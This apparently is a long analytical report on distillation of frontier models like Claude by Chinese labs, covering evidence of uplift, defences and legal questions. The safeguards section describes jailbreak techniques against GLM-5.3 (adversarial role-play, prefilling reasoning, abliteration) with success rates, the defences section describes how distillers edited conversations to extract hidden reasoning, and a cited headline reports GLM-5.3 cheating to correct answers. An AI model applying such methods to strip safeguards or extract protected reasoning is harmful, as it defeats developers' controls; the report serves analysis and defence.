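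Published methods are also an incomplete record, because a company that distilled Claude in breach of Anthropic's terms would be unlikely to say so in its technical report.

A stronger objection is that Claude may have helped with the reinforcement learning itself. According to the Zyphra developer, the hard part is building varied practice problems with graders that the model can't cheat. Anthropic alleges that Alibaba used Claude to develop such practice environments, and that Zhipu had Claude write tasks, solutions and tests. A model that learned only from its own attempts could therefore still have benefited a good deal from Claude.

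How much a lab gains from distilling Claude depends on how good its next-best teacher model is. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert says that the best teacher is often a smaller, unexpected model, and that open models may be easier to distil from. If a free model can write practice problems nearly as good as Claude's, a lab that can no longer use Claude loses only that difference in quality.

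Distillation can also make up for a shortage of chips, because the teacher model runs on somebody else's computers. Lambert points out that getting into a banned API is much easier than smuggling tens of thousands of chips. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* cites a Federal Reserve analysis that gives the United States about 74 per cent of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China 14 per cent. Distillation is one possible explanation for how Chinese labs stay so close with so much less capacity, but the article also describes smuggled chips and data centres in Southeast Asia.

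### Models that call themselves Claude

Some Chinese models have told users that they are Claude. Lambert thinks their makers trained them on Claude's reasoning and that they picked up its habitual phrases in the process. This is good evidence that the training data included text from Claude, but the text could have come from the public web, where it is now common. It also doesn't show how much of the text there was or whether it improved the models. In 2023, Gudibande and colleagues trained copies of ChatGPT that sounded much like the original but lacked its ability.

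The number of exchanges is also a poor guide to ability. The Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports Anthropic's tests of Zhipu's GLM-5.3, released in August 2026. GLM-5.3 built a complete working attack on the Chrome browser in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In a second test, which required taking full control of a program, GLM-5.3 succeeded 4 per cent of the time and Mythos 6 per cent. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored zero, although Anthropic had counted several times as many exchanges for Moonshot and DeepSeek as for Zhipu.

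Zhipu seems to have done better because it aimed at this skill. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Zhipu trained GLM-5.3 specifically for it. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the company as saying that every gain came from post-training, the stages after pretraining. Anthropic alleges that Zhipu turned public data on software flaws into hacking challenges, distilled the solutions from another American lab's best model, and had Claude Opus 4.6 grade them. These accounts are compatible, because distilled examples and reinforcement learning are both part of post-training. Outsiders can't tell which contributed more without Zhipu's records.

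Anthropic saw no attempts to distil Mythos Preview, so GLM-5.3 came close to matching a model that Zhipu apparently never queried. However, distilling the other American model may have helped just as much.

Release dates raise doubts about the White House's July 2026 accusation that Moonshot copied Claude Fable, which Axios reported in *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). Customers had been able to use Fable for only a few weeks by then, because Anthropic had withdrawn it for much of June. Lambert thinks Fable probably had no effect on Moonshot's Kimi K3. Moonshot might have had time for a late round of fine-tuning, but it couldn't have built the model around Fable's answers.

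### Why a short lag doesn't prove copying

Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average since 2023, according to Just Security. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks model capabilities, puts the lag at about four months since January 2026.

Other estimates cover hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, which came out in June 2026 and was then the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) at hacking tasks. It roughly matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, on narrow tasks and Opus 4.5, which was seven months older, on another measure. AISI had earlier estimated a lag of six to ten months. NIST estimated that GLM-5.3 lagged by about four months, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

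A lab could be four months behind a rival with or without distillation, so the lag doesn't show whether it copied. Suppose one lab spends a month collecting answers from a rival's new model, two months training on them and a month testing the result. Another lab never queries the rival's model but reads papers, hires people who know the methods, and needs four months to reproduce the same abilities. Both labs release their models four months after the rival.

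Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that labs with less computing power probably don't invent better methods faster than labs with more, since OpenAI and Google produced many of the most important ones. That makes it less likely that Chinese ingenuity alone explains the short lag. But a lab can also reproduce other people's methods without using any answers from Claude.

The lag also depends on the test and on when companies choose to release. The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multi-step attacks, and the model completed 3 at least once. According to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), Irregular had seen similar progress in closed models beginning with GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. That would put GLM-5.3 about eight months behind, twice NIST's estimate. Lambert adds that the way Chinese labs approach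 benchmarks makes them look a bit closer than they are.

The history of the gap doesn't fit the agencies' claim very well. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the American think tank SCSP, estimates scores from a chart of Epoch's index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks. The gap fell from roughly 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. It then grew to about 9 points by November 2025, although the agencies say the campaigns had been running since at least late 2024. In a later comparison, Claude Fable 5 scored 163 and Kimi K3 scored 158. The frontier has recently been rising by about 14 points a year, so a 5-point gap is about four months of progress.

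Most of the narrowing therefore came before nearly all the exchanges Anthropic has counted. This timing is only weak evidence against the agencies, because nobody published counts for the earlier years, when some Chinese researchers were already training models on OpenAI's outputs. SCSP cautions that "convergence does not establish causation".

### Is 300 billion tokens a lot?

Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba. Assuming each produced 2,000 tokens, the total would be about 302 billion tokens, only 2 per cent of the text on which DeepSeek pretrained V3. But the number of exchanges is about 190 times the 800,000 examples DeepSeek used to train its small R1 models.

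The 2 per cent figure may understate how useful the collection is. Most pretraining data is ordinary text, whereas a lab chooses distilled text to teach particular skills, so a small amount can matter a great deal. The R1 models learned to reason from 4.3 billion tokens, or 0.03 per cent of V3's pretraining data. The figure also compares one company's exchanges with another company's pretraining data. The same exchanges would be under 1 per cent of the 36 trillion tokens that Alibaba reported for Qwen3.

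The figure of 190, by contrast, is too high. DeepSeek had already removed the bad answers from its 800,000 examples, which were also longer, at about 5,400 tokens each. Counting tokens instead of examples lowers the ratio from 190 to 70. The ratio also depends heavily on the length of an exchange and the share of exchanges that Alibaba kept.

| Assumption | Total tokens | Share of V3's pretraining | Multiple of the R1 examples |
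|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens each, one in ten kept | 30 billion | 0.2% | 7 |
| 2,000 tokens each, all kept | 302 billion | 2% | 70 |
| 10,000 tokens each, all kept | 1.5 trillion | 10% | 350 |
| 25,000 tokens each, all kept | 3.8 trillion | 26% | 880 |

The two longer lengths come from Interconnects, where Lambert used them to estimate that Moonshot and MiniMax had collected between 150 and 400 billion tokens by February. If these lengths include what the user sends, they probably overstate the amount of new text, because a programming agent sends much of the earlier conversation again at every step.

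Lambert called even that February estimate a substantial amount that could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. Olmo 3's examples for the equivalent stage came to 20 billion tokens, and he thought ten times as many would be reasonable. So Alibaba may well have had all the distilled text it could use. If so, further exchanges would have added little, which is another reason to distrust an argument based on scale alone.

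He was more dismissive of DeepSeek, whose 150,000 exchanges he took for a small team's experiment. That was reasonable in February, but at the rate Anthropic reports for July, DeepSeek would have made that many in about four hours.

### Does copying remove the safeguards?

Anthropic says Claude's safeguards don't carry over to distilled models. It also says its own research found that a distilled model can help people acquire dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even if the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects. The reasoning is that general problem-solving ability carries over from one subject to another. That is plausible, but Anthropic's September report gives no figures.

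The most detailed evidence on a recent Chinese model concerns GLM-5.3. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an Anthropic study, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. Tom's Hardware describes three of these techniques. Asking the model to play an adversarial agent worked 64 per cent of the time, and writing the start of its reasoning for it worked 92 per cent of the time. The third, abliteration, alters the weights to remove the model's tendency to refuse, after which GLM-5.3 refused only 6 per cent of harmful requests.

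Before that alteration, though, GLM-5.3 had refused about as often as Anthropic's models. Zhipu says it trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, Baptista and Chen report. But anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the screening and can train or edit away the refusals.

Irregular's independent tests used the officially released version of GLM-5.3, which refused none of the 13 attack scenarios. That seems to conflict with the high refusal rate in Anthropic's test. The results may differ because a long task inside a simulated network looks like authorised security work, while an openly harmful request does not.

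American government evaluators have found similar weaknesses in other Chinese models. CAISI, the part of NIST that tests AI models, reported that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help build attacks and blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models' safeguards did. But GLM-5.2 appeared to resist jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's refusals) better than the other Chinese open-weight models CAISI had tested. CAISI and its British counterpart also found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations.

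In 2025 CAISI had found a much wider gap between Chinese and American models. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study* reports that DeepSeek's models complied with 95 to 100 per cent of harmful requests when testers used public jailbreaks, compared with 5 to 12 per cent for American models. One of those American models, gpt-oss, is also open-weight. That suggests a developer can release a model's weights and still make it fairly resistant to jailbreaks, even if a determined user can alter it later.

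None of these tests shows that distillation weakened the safeguards. Abliteration would work on GLM-5.3 even if Zhipu had built it without distillation. The contrast with Claude comes partly from how the models are released, since outsiders can't edit Claude's weights or switch off the filters around it. Chinese developers may also do less safety training. Distillation could still matter indirectly, by helping a company that releases models with weak safeguards reach dangerous abilities sooner. The size of this effect depends on how much ability the company gains from distillation.

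### An experiment that would settle it

Researchers could measure the gain by training four copies of one base model, ideally one whose pretraining data contained little text written by AI. The copies would differ only in the help they received:

1. The first would start from its own attempts at a set of problems, after the researchers had discarded the wrong ones.
2. The second would start from the best open model's answers to the same problems.
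3. The third would start from a frontier model's answers, with the developer's permission.
4. The fourth would get the frontier model's answers too, and the frontier model would also write its practice problems and graders.

The researchers would then give all four copies the same amount of reinforcement learning and run them on tests that none of the teachers had seen. If the third copy scored 3.5 points higher than the second on Epoch's index, the frontier teacher would have added the equivalent of about three months of progress at the current pace. The researchers should also measure how much extra computing the second copy needed to catch up. If 10 per cent more were enough, Lambert would be right about the answers themselves. If it couldn't catch up on any budget a Chinese lab could afford, the agencies would have a strong case. The fourth copy would show whether the larger gain comes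 from help with reinforcement learning, which neither side has measured.

The researchers could use the same four copies to settle whether copying weakens safeguards. They would give all four identical safety training and compare how often each refused harmful requests. If the third copy refused less often than the first, copying itself would be the cause.

Anthropic could run most of this now, since it has a suitable teacher model and says it has already studied distillation. Because Anthropic is a party to the dispute, the result would be more convincing if an institute such as AISI chose the tests and published the design beforehand.

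## How do labs try to stop distillation, and does it work?

A lab can turn away customers it suspects of distilling, block requests that look like data collection, and withhold or change the parts of an answer that are most useful for training, but it can't stop customers from keeping the answers it sells them. In October 2026 Anthropic claimed that its new defences had cut the data distillers get from Claude by about 90 to 99 per cent. Anthropic's defences probably did improve, but its claim is much weaker evidence that Chinese labs are getting less help from American models overall.

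### Finding and closing accounts

Anthropic refuses to sell to Chinese companies, for security reasons according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Firms Hit Claude with Distillation Attacks, Anthropic Warns*. Proxy services exist largely to get around this refusal, so Anthropic looks for accounts that belong to them. Anthropic says its systems can require proof of identity from accounts that seem to be reselling Claude or operating from China, Russia or Iran. It bans accounts that fail the check.

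Checking only suspicious accounts spares most customers the trouble, but it lets a distiller work for some time before being checked. Checking everyone would put off honest customers and still wouldn't stop a proxy that pays people to pass the checks. But it would make each account more expensive, which matters to a business that needs thousands of them.

The NSA, CISA and the FBI advise labs to watch for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, subscriptions with far more usage than their price suggests, and accounts with as much traffic as a large company would generate. An enthusiastic programmer could easily trigger the first two. Anthropic therefore looks for patterns across accounts, such as similar wording, shared payment methods and the timing of requests, according to KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*.

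Anthropic tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation before banning them, so that it can close a whole network at once. Otherwise the operator could learn from the first few bans and disguise the remaining accounts better. But a distiller can keep collecting answers while Anthropic investigates. Anthropic says it caught MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, yet Anthropic counted more than 13 million exchanges in that campaign.

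Anthropic has since banned some accounts less than two hours after a campaign began, according to Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*. Bans that fast could force a copier to open many more accounts. At the peak of the campaign that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba, about 3,500 accounts made nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or roughly 860 each. If Anthropic had banned every account after two hours, each would have made only about 70, and Alibaba would have needed some 42,000 new accounts a day to maintain that volume. Alibaba could have made more exchanges through each account instead, but the accounts would have been easier to spot, and Anthropic's usage caps on persistent abusers also limit that option.

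Labs can also warn one another. The same proxies resell several companies' models, so a payment card that Anthropic has linked to a proxy could help OpenAI find that proxy's accounts on its own service. The three agencies want labs, cloud companies and resellers to compare their records because each may see only a small, ordinary-looking part of a campaign. But labs would then be giving their competitors information about customers, some of whom will be innocent.

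In its April memo, the White House laid out plans to tell American labs about foreign distillation attempts, help them coordinate, and work with them on best practices, Security Management's *Distillation AI Systems* reports. Lawfare doubted that this would deter China's labs, but the plan could still help American labs find proxy accounts sooner.

### Blocking the request

An account that looks ordinary may still send suspicious requests. Anthropic runs classifiers, models that sort requests, to find attempts to extract Claude's reasoning. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* describes a two-stage system. In systems like this, a model that needs little compute usually screens every request, and a more thorough one examines those it flags. Anthropic had its own staff and outside teams try to get past the classifiers, and then fixed the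 weaknesses they found.

Distillation is hard to detect because people have good reasons to ask a model how it reached an answer. A pupil who asks for every step of a proof wants much the same text as a distiller does. Sending 50,000 coordinated requests of this kind probably isn't innocent, but a company testing Claude before buying it may also send thousands of similar questions. A classifier that checks one request at a time can't tell these cases apart, so labs combine it with evidence about accounts.

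A distiller can also keep trying until something works. Claude rejected the vast majority of one lab's 12,000 test requests, but the few successes were enough for the lab to start a larger campaign. A classifier that very rarely fails may therefore give little protection if the distiller can make thousands of attempts and repeat the one that works.

On 24 September 2026 Anthropic began charging for some of the requests it blocks. The charges are meant to make repeated attempts expensive, but they are unlikely to deter testing. At an assumed ten cents a request, 12,000 blocked requests would cost $1,200, which is trivial for a company training a frontier model. The charges should matter more in a full campaign, where a million blocked requests a day would cost $100,000. Bans are probably more useful against testing, because each one forces the distiller to find another account.

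### Hiding the reasoning

Anthropic's most important defences protect Claude's reasoning. Customers now normally see a summary of the reasoning instead of the full text, so a student model trained on the summary misses many of the false starts and checks.

Claude still needs its earlier reasoning when a conversation continues. Anthropic gives the customer's software a coded reference to the reasoning, and the software sends it back with the next request so that Anthropic's servers can look up the original. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek found a way to use a saved reference in a new session and have Claude turn it back into readable text.

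Anthropic has added three restrictions in response:

- API accounts created since 31 August can't alter certain parts of a conversation that come before Claude's reasoning. Attackers had edited these parts to make Claude reveal it.
- Older models, which have weaker protection, can't read reasoning produced by the newest ones.
- With Claude Sonnet 5.5, only the organisation that made the original request can use the reasoning again.

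The last restriction should be a particular nuisance for proxies, because they spread work over many accounts. A distiller can no longer collect reasoning through one organisation's account and try to extract it through another's.

These measures also reduce the value of second-hand transcripts. A proxy can save and sell only what its users receive, so if they receive summaries, it has only summaries to sell. Identity checks and classifiers don't give this protection, because the people who created the transcripts may have been using Claude for ordinary work.

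Hiding the reasoning still leaves a lot to copy. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* treats final answers, reasoning summaries and records of tool use as the baseline that a distiller can always collect, because ordinary users see them too. A lab can also learn from a model without seeing its reasoning. Zhipu allegedly had Claude grade answers and write practice tasks, and a grade is just as useful to Zhipu without Claude's reasoning.

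The new restrictions also cause problems for honest developers. If an automated assistant deletes the wrong file, its developer would want to read its full reasoning, but a summary may omit the step that went wrong. Some developers had to rewrite their software to comply. The affected software might, for example, shorten a long conversation to save money or change Claude's tools halfway through a task.

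### Watermarks

A lab can also mark its text so that a student model carries traces of the mark. In one common scheme, the lab uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, dividing it anew for each token the model writes. It then makes the model choose green tokens slightly more often. Readers don't notice, but anyone with the key can count the green tokens and see that there are more than chance would produce.

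A student model trained on this text may pick up a weak version of the same preference. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) showed in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* that they could detect this preference in an open-weight student with high confidence even when only 5 per cent of its training text was watermarked.

The test works because a small preference for green tokens becomes obvious over enough text. If half the vocabulary is green, an unmarked model should use green tokens about half the time. A student that uses them 51 per cent of the time will produce about 51,000 in a sample of 100,000 tokens. An unmarked model would produce that many by chance in less than one in a billion samples. In a sample of 1,000 tokens, the student would produce about 510, and an unmarked model would produce at least that many roughly a quarter of the time.

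Watermarks could provide evidence of distillation afterwards, though they don't prevent it. That evidence would be better than a model calling itself Claude, but a distiller may weaken the mark by having another model rewrite the text. A positive result also wouldn't show how the text reached the student model. A company that trained on public web pages full of Claude's writing might test positive without ever opening a Claude account. The defences Anthropic described in September did not include a watermark.

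### Text that teaches badly

Researchers have tried to produce text that people can use but from which a student model learns little. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025) proposed one method in *Antidistillation Sampling*. It changes the probabilities with which the teacher picks its next token:

$$q_i \propto \exp\left(\frac{z_i}{T} + \lambda \Delta_i\right)$$

As before, $z_i$ is the teacher's score for token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature. The new term, $\Delta_i$, estimates how much worse a student would do on a set of test problems after training on that token. The setting $\lambda$ controls the weight of this term. At zero, the teacher generates text normally, and higher values make tokens that would harm a student's performance more likely.

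Take the sentence "She poured the tea into the" again, with scores of 4 for "cup", 2 for "mug" and 0 for "bathtub", and a temperature of 1. Suppose that only "bathtub" would harm a student, with a $\Delta$ of 2. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, the probability of "bathtub" rises from 1.6 to 4.2 per cent. If $\lambda$ is 1.5, it rises to 24.5 per cent, so the teacher's own customers would also get "bathtub" about a quarter of the time.

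In tests on mathematics problems, student models learned much less from the altered reasoning than from the ordinary reasoning of an equally accurate teacher. But a stronger setting also lowered the teacher's accuracy, so a lab has to decide how many correct answers it will give up to spoil a rival's training data. A commercial lab would probably accept only a very small loss, because its customers pay for accuracy.

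A distiller can't remove the altered text just by discarding wrong answers, since an answer may be right even when its working is bad training data. But the lab doesn't have the rival's student model, so it has to estimate the harm with a small model of its own, and the estimate may be poor for a much larger or very different student. The lab also has to run that small model for every token the teacher writes, which takes extra compute.

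### Giving suspects worse answers on purpose

The American agencies recommend a more targeted version of this idea, in which labs "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers to make their campaigns less rewarding.

Altering answers can make more sense than banning the accounts, because a ban alerts the operator, who then moves to other accounts, as Alibaba allegedly did. Altered answers may go unnoticed for weeks. A distiller that trains on them wastes computing power and may have to throw away good data along with the bad.

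But the lab will sometimes mistake an honest user for a distiller, and that user is then much worse off than with a ban. Users know when their requests fail, and can complain or switch to another model. If they get a subtly worse answer instead, they may put faulty code into a product or repeat a wrong figure in a report. The agencies themselves warn that Chinese companies have sophisticated systems for detecting such countermeasures. Honest users probably don't, so they may be less likely than distillers to notice.

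Altered answers can reach innocent people even when the lab has identified the distiller correctly. If Anthropic had altered its replies to the requests that Moonshot allegedly relayed, people who thought they were using Kimi would have received the altered replies. Altered answers would also reach students and programmers who share a proxy with a distiller.

Withholding detail is much easier to justify than inserting deliberate errors. A lab can give suspects a correct answer without an explanation, or tell them that it has moved them to a weaker model. Deliberate errors would also damage trust among users who aren't under suspicion, because they couldn't tell whether their own answers had been altered. Anthropic says it blocks requests that it is confident belong to a distillation campaign and bans the accounts. That is a better policy than inserting errors, even if distillers learn more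 from being blocked.

### Anthropic's October results

On 12 October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* reported what it called early evidence that its new methods had reduced the amount of reasoning text distillers extracted from Claude. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* quotes the company as saying the number of reasoning tokens was "10 to 100 times lower than it was before". Anthropic also said it had banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation campaigns, and that its safety system wrongly flagged less than 0.1 per cent of legitimate requests.

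A 90 per cent reduction leaves distillers with ten times as much data as a 99 per cent reduction. The campaign attributed to Alibaba would have collected 302 billion tokens if each exchange averaged 2,000. A 90 per cent cut would have left 30 billion, and a 99 per cent cut 3 billion. DeepSeek trained its small R1 models on 4.3 billion, so even the smaller amount could be useful. The comparison is rough, because not all of Alibaba's tokens would have been reasoning and DeepSeek had already filtered its own. But a determined lab might still get a useful amount of data in a few months, at least if Anthropic's true figure is nearer 90 per cent.

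Anthropic describes progress "in recent months", but when it published the result, some of the restrictions on new accounts had applied for only six weeks, and it had been charging for blocked requests for only 18 days. The result also depends on which earlier weeks Anthropic uses for comparison. Distillation comes in campaigns, and a company may stop querying Claude because it has collected enough data for its next model. If Anthropic compared a quiet September with the busiest weeks of the summer, some of the reduction would have happened without any new defences.

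Anthropic can also count only the distillation it detects. If a distiller learns to look exactly like a group of ordinary programmers, its tokens disappear from Anthropic's total and the defences appear to have improved. Anthropic has probably also got better at finding distillers, which raises the total, but outsiders can't tell how large either effect is. KultureGeek points out that these are Anthropic's own measurements, with no independent audit.

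According to Clubic, Anthropic acknowledges that it doesn't know how long its protections will withstand new distillation techniques, and the evidence so far comes from internal evaluations. Those evaluations can include only attacks that Anthropic or its testers have thought of. The labs trying to distill its models have already got past earlier protections, and they have had only a few weeks to study the new ones.

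The company also said its system was "roughly as robust as those that prevent Claude from helping build bioweapons". But Anthropic's automated system has beaten human testers at finding ways around the biological filters, and a rival lab has the skill to build a similar one to get around the distillation classifiers.

An outside tester could check the result without seeing Anthropic's records. The tester would get a fixed budget and permission to extract as much of Claude's reasoning as possible, first against the old defences and then against the new ones. A tenfold rise in the cost of extracting a million tokens would strongly support Anthropic's claim. Proxy prices would provide some evidence too, because the steep discounts that proxies offer ought to shrink if Anthropic is closing accounts much faster.

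### What OpenAI and Google do

OpenAI uses classifiers and API restrictions, investigates coordinated campaigns, and trains its models to resist extraction. In an internal test, automated attackers tried to recover the reasoning a model had used to answer an earlier prompt. OpenAI reports an average success rate of 54.0 per cent against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2 per cent against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated ones.

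This was a better-defined test than Anthropic's measurement, because OpenAI knew which attempts were attacks. The attackers also changed their approach in response to the defences. But OpenAI ran the test itself, and the test measured how often attacks succeeded, not how much data real distillers obtained. A low average success rate can also hide a few methods that work well. If 0.2 per cent of 12,000 different methods succeeded, a distiller would have 24 to choose from, and one might be enough until OpenAI noticed.

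Unless OpenAI's automated attackers were much better than real ones, the 54 per cent figure means that reasoning was fairly easy to extract from its flagship model before the update. OpenAI had been complaining about distillation since early 2025, but was apparently still selling a model with weak protection against it in autumn 2026.

Google has reported an attack on Gemini that involved 100,000 queries, according to Lawfare. Google said its systems recognised the attack as it happened and protected the model's reasoning, which it shows to developers only in summary. Catching one attack of this size isn't very strong evidence that Google's defences work, because the campaign that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba made as many exchanges in about 48 minutes at its peak rate.

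### 100,000 wrongly blocked requests

Even a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent can block many honest requests, because frontier labs handle so many. If Anthropic's classifiers examined 100 million honest requests and wrongly blocked 0.1 per cent of them, they would block 100,000. Anthropic says the true rate is lower, so fewer than 100,000 would be blocked at that assumed volume.

Whether that is acceptable depends partly on how many distillers the classifiers catch. Suppose there are also 1 million distillation requests and the classifiers block 90 per cent of them. They block 900,000 distillation requests and 100,000 honest ones, so one block in ten is a mistake. If the defences work and distillation falls to 100,000 requests, the classifiers block 90,000 of those and still block 100,000 honest ones, so more than half of all blocks are mistakes. As distillation declines, each block becomes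 weaker evidence that the customer did something wrong, so Anthropic should become more careful about banning people.

Wrongful blocks also won't affect all users equally. A person who asks Claude a few questions a day will probably never notice one. If mistakes were random and the rate were 0.1 per cent, a programming agent that makes 500 requests a day would have about a 39 per cent chance of being wrongly blocked at least once that day. In practice, mistakes will cluster among people whose work resembles distillation, such as researchers who study how models reason or companies that run large comparisons, and they could be blocked repeatedly.

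Anthropic may also charge these customers for the wrongly blocked requests. KultureGeek reports that it charges for certain blocked requests only where it thinks the filter is wrong less than 0.1 per cent of the time. The sums are small, but customers who did nothing wrong will reasonably object to paying for an answer they didn't get. Anthropic could fix this cheaply by refunding customers who successfully appeal. Refunding all 100,000 wrong blocks would cost $10,000, assuming a charge of ten cents each.

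Anthropic itself has accepted a much larger cost. The Tribune reports that the company turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic from malicious networks. At an assumed average price of $5 per million tokens, each trillion would be worth $5 million. Anthropic would never have collected some of that money, since proxies also use stolen cards and free credits. The company is large enough to afford losing even tens of millions of dollars, but a smaller lab might find it harder to refuse the business.

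### Moving to another model

Zhipu's campaign is the best-documented case of a defence working but the distiller getting help anyway. Zhipu first tried to learn hacking skills from Claude Fable, which has stricter cyber safeguards than Anthropic's other models. The safeguards degraded its attempts so much that it gave up. Anthropic says it saw Zhipu's employees switch to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American lab's best model, expressly because they thought those models had weaker safeguards.

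Zhipu then released GLM-5.3, which came close to Anthropic's most capable hacking model in one of the company's tests. The safeguards on Fable may have slowed Zhipu down, and Zhipu may have learned less from the alternative models than it would have from Fable. But the safeguards clearly didn't stop it from building a model with strong hacking skills. Anthropic can partly address this by protecting its older models as well as its newest. All it can do about the other lab's model is share what it knows.

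Anthropic's October figure wouldn't show this kind of movement. Suppose Chinese labs were collecting 100 billion tokens of reasoning a month from American models. Anthropic detected 70 billion of them coming from Claude and missed another 10 billion, and the other 20 billion came from competitors' models. New defences then cut the detected 70 billion by 90 per cent, to 7 billion. The effect on the total depends on how much of the lost 63 billion the labs replace by disguising themselves better or by turning to competitors' models.

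| Share of the lost tokens that distillers replace | Total they still collect | Fall that Anthropic measures | Fall in the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37 billion | 90% | 63% |
| Half | 68.5 billion | 90% | 31.5% |
| All | 100 billion | 90% | 0% |

Given what Zhipu did, distillers will probably replace some of the data they lose. They probably won't replace all of it, because other labs are improving their defences too and a second-choice model may be a worse teacher. Distillers can also buy transcripts, though new ones should contain less of Claude's reasoning, and they keep every trace they collected before the defences improved.

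Better defences against distillation can only limit future models. In April Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued that the abilities of distilled models might not last as detection improves, according to Axios. But making Claude harder to copy, as it now is, doesn't make GLM-5.3 any worse, and anyone who has downloaded GLM-5.3's weights can keep using them. Better defences could slow the next generation of models if Chinese labs can't find another good model to distil. Whether they can depends as much on the least protected of the leading American models as on the best protected one.

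## Is distillation theft in law?

Distillation is probably not theft under American law, at least if the distiller is an honest customer. Theft normally means taking something that belongs to somebody else. A lab that sells an answer still has its model, and it usually has no property right in the answer. But distillation can break a contract, and the use of false identities and stolen cards that labs complain about is unlawful however the answers are used.

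Anthropic's own accusation in February 2026 was fairly narrow. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes the company as saying that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had violated its terms of service and regional restrictions. Anthropic announced no lawsuit. No American frontier lab appears to have sued anyone over distillation since then, and *Learning or Extraction?* (Tiwari, 2026), a survey of the law published in November, names no such case, so lawyers have to argue from disputes over insurance quotes, legal research and medical chatbots.

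### Contract

Tiwari calls contract the most direct tool the labs have. To win a contract claim, a lab must show that it had an agreement with the defendant, that the defendant broke it, and that the lab suffered a loss as a result. The big labs' terms forbid customers from training competing models on the outputs, so a company that accepts those terms in its own name and does so anyway is in breach.

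Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, doubt that courts would enforce the promise. They argue that if a lab has no copyright in its model's weights or answers, it is unclear what it is licensing. A term that stops people from copying text nobody owns then works like a private copyright, created by a company instead of by Congress. Federal copyright law preempts, or overrides, state-law claims that come too close to copyright, and these can include contract claims. Henderson and Lemley expect terms against competition to do even worse in court than terms against harmful uses.

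American courts disagree about preemption. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a man bought a CD-ROM of telephone listings, which nobody could copyright, and sold access to the data online in breach of the licence. The federal appeal court in Chicago enforced the licence, reasoning that a copyright binds everybody while a contract binds only the people who agree to it. In 2022 the appeal court in New York ruled against Genius, a website that publishes song lyrics it mostly doesn't own. Genius had sued Google for copying the lyrics in breach of the site's terms, but the court considered this essentially a copyright claim.

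An AI lab could argue that its clause differs from Genius's because it lets customers copy the answers and forbids only one use of them. That is a decent argument, but California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, separately voids many contracts that restrain people from doing business. For agreements between companies, its courts ask whether the restraint is reasonable. A ban on copying a product through its own outputs might pass that test more easily than a ban on making any competing model.

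Henderson and Lemley also pointed out that no model developer had sued for damages or an injunction under these terms. That is no longer true. OpenEvidence, an American company that makes an AI assistant for doctors, has sued several competitors. In its case against Doximity, it dropped its trade-secret and copyright claims, but its contract claims survived a motion to dismiss, according to *Refining IP Strategy for AI Models Amid Prompt-Injection, Model Extraction*, by the law firm Steptoe. Steptoe concludes that AI companies should write strong terms, which is nearly the opposite of the lesson Henderson and Lemley draw.

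Surviving a motion to dismiss means only that the claims could succeed if OpenEvidence proves its allegations. In an older dispute, a company called hiQ sued LinkedIn, which had told it to stop collecting data from members' public profiles. LinkedIn counterclaimed for breach of contract, and in 2022 a federal judge found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's terms, partly by having contractors use false accounts. LinkedIn didn't own the profiles either. So the terms probably have some legal force against a customer who accepted them, though a well-funded defendant could still win on preemption.

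Contract terms offer less protection against someone who never accepted them. Tiwari argues that a competitor who buys answers from a data broker, or sends its questions through an intermediary, may breach no contract at all. This seems a little too generous to the competitor, because American law lets a company sue an outsider who knowingly gets a customer to break a contract. Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, made this claim as well as a copyright claim against ROSS Intelligence, a start-up that obtained Westlaw material through a contractor. A lab would have to prove that the buyer knew about the ban and intended the customer to break it, which is harder than proving that someone signed a contract.

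A lab that wins its lawsuit may still be unable to collect damages. An American court can seize a defendant's assets in the United States, and Uren reports that Anthropic told lawmakers Alibaba has business operations there. A Chinese company with no American assets could ignore the judgment unless a Chinese court enforced it. Chinese courts have enforced a few American commercial judgments, but one against a national AI champion would be harder to enforce. Arbitration might work better, because China has signed the international convention on enforcing arbitration awards.

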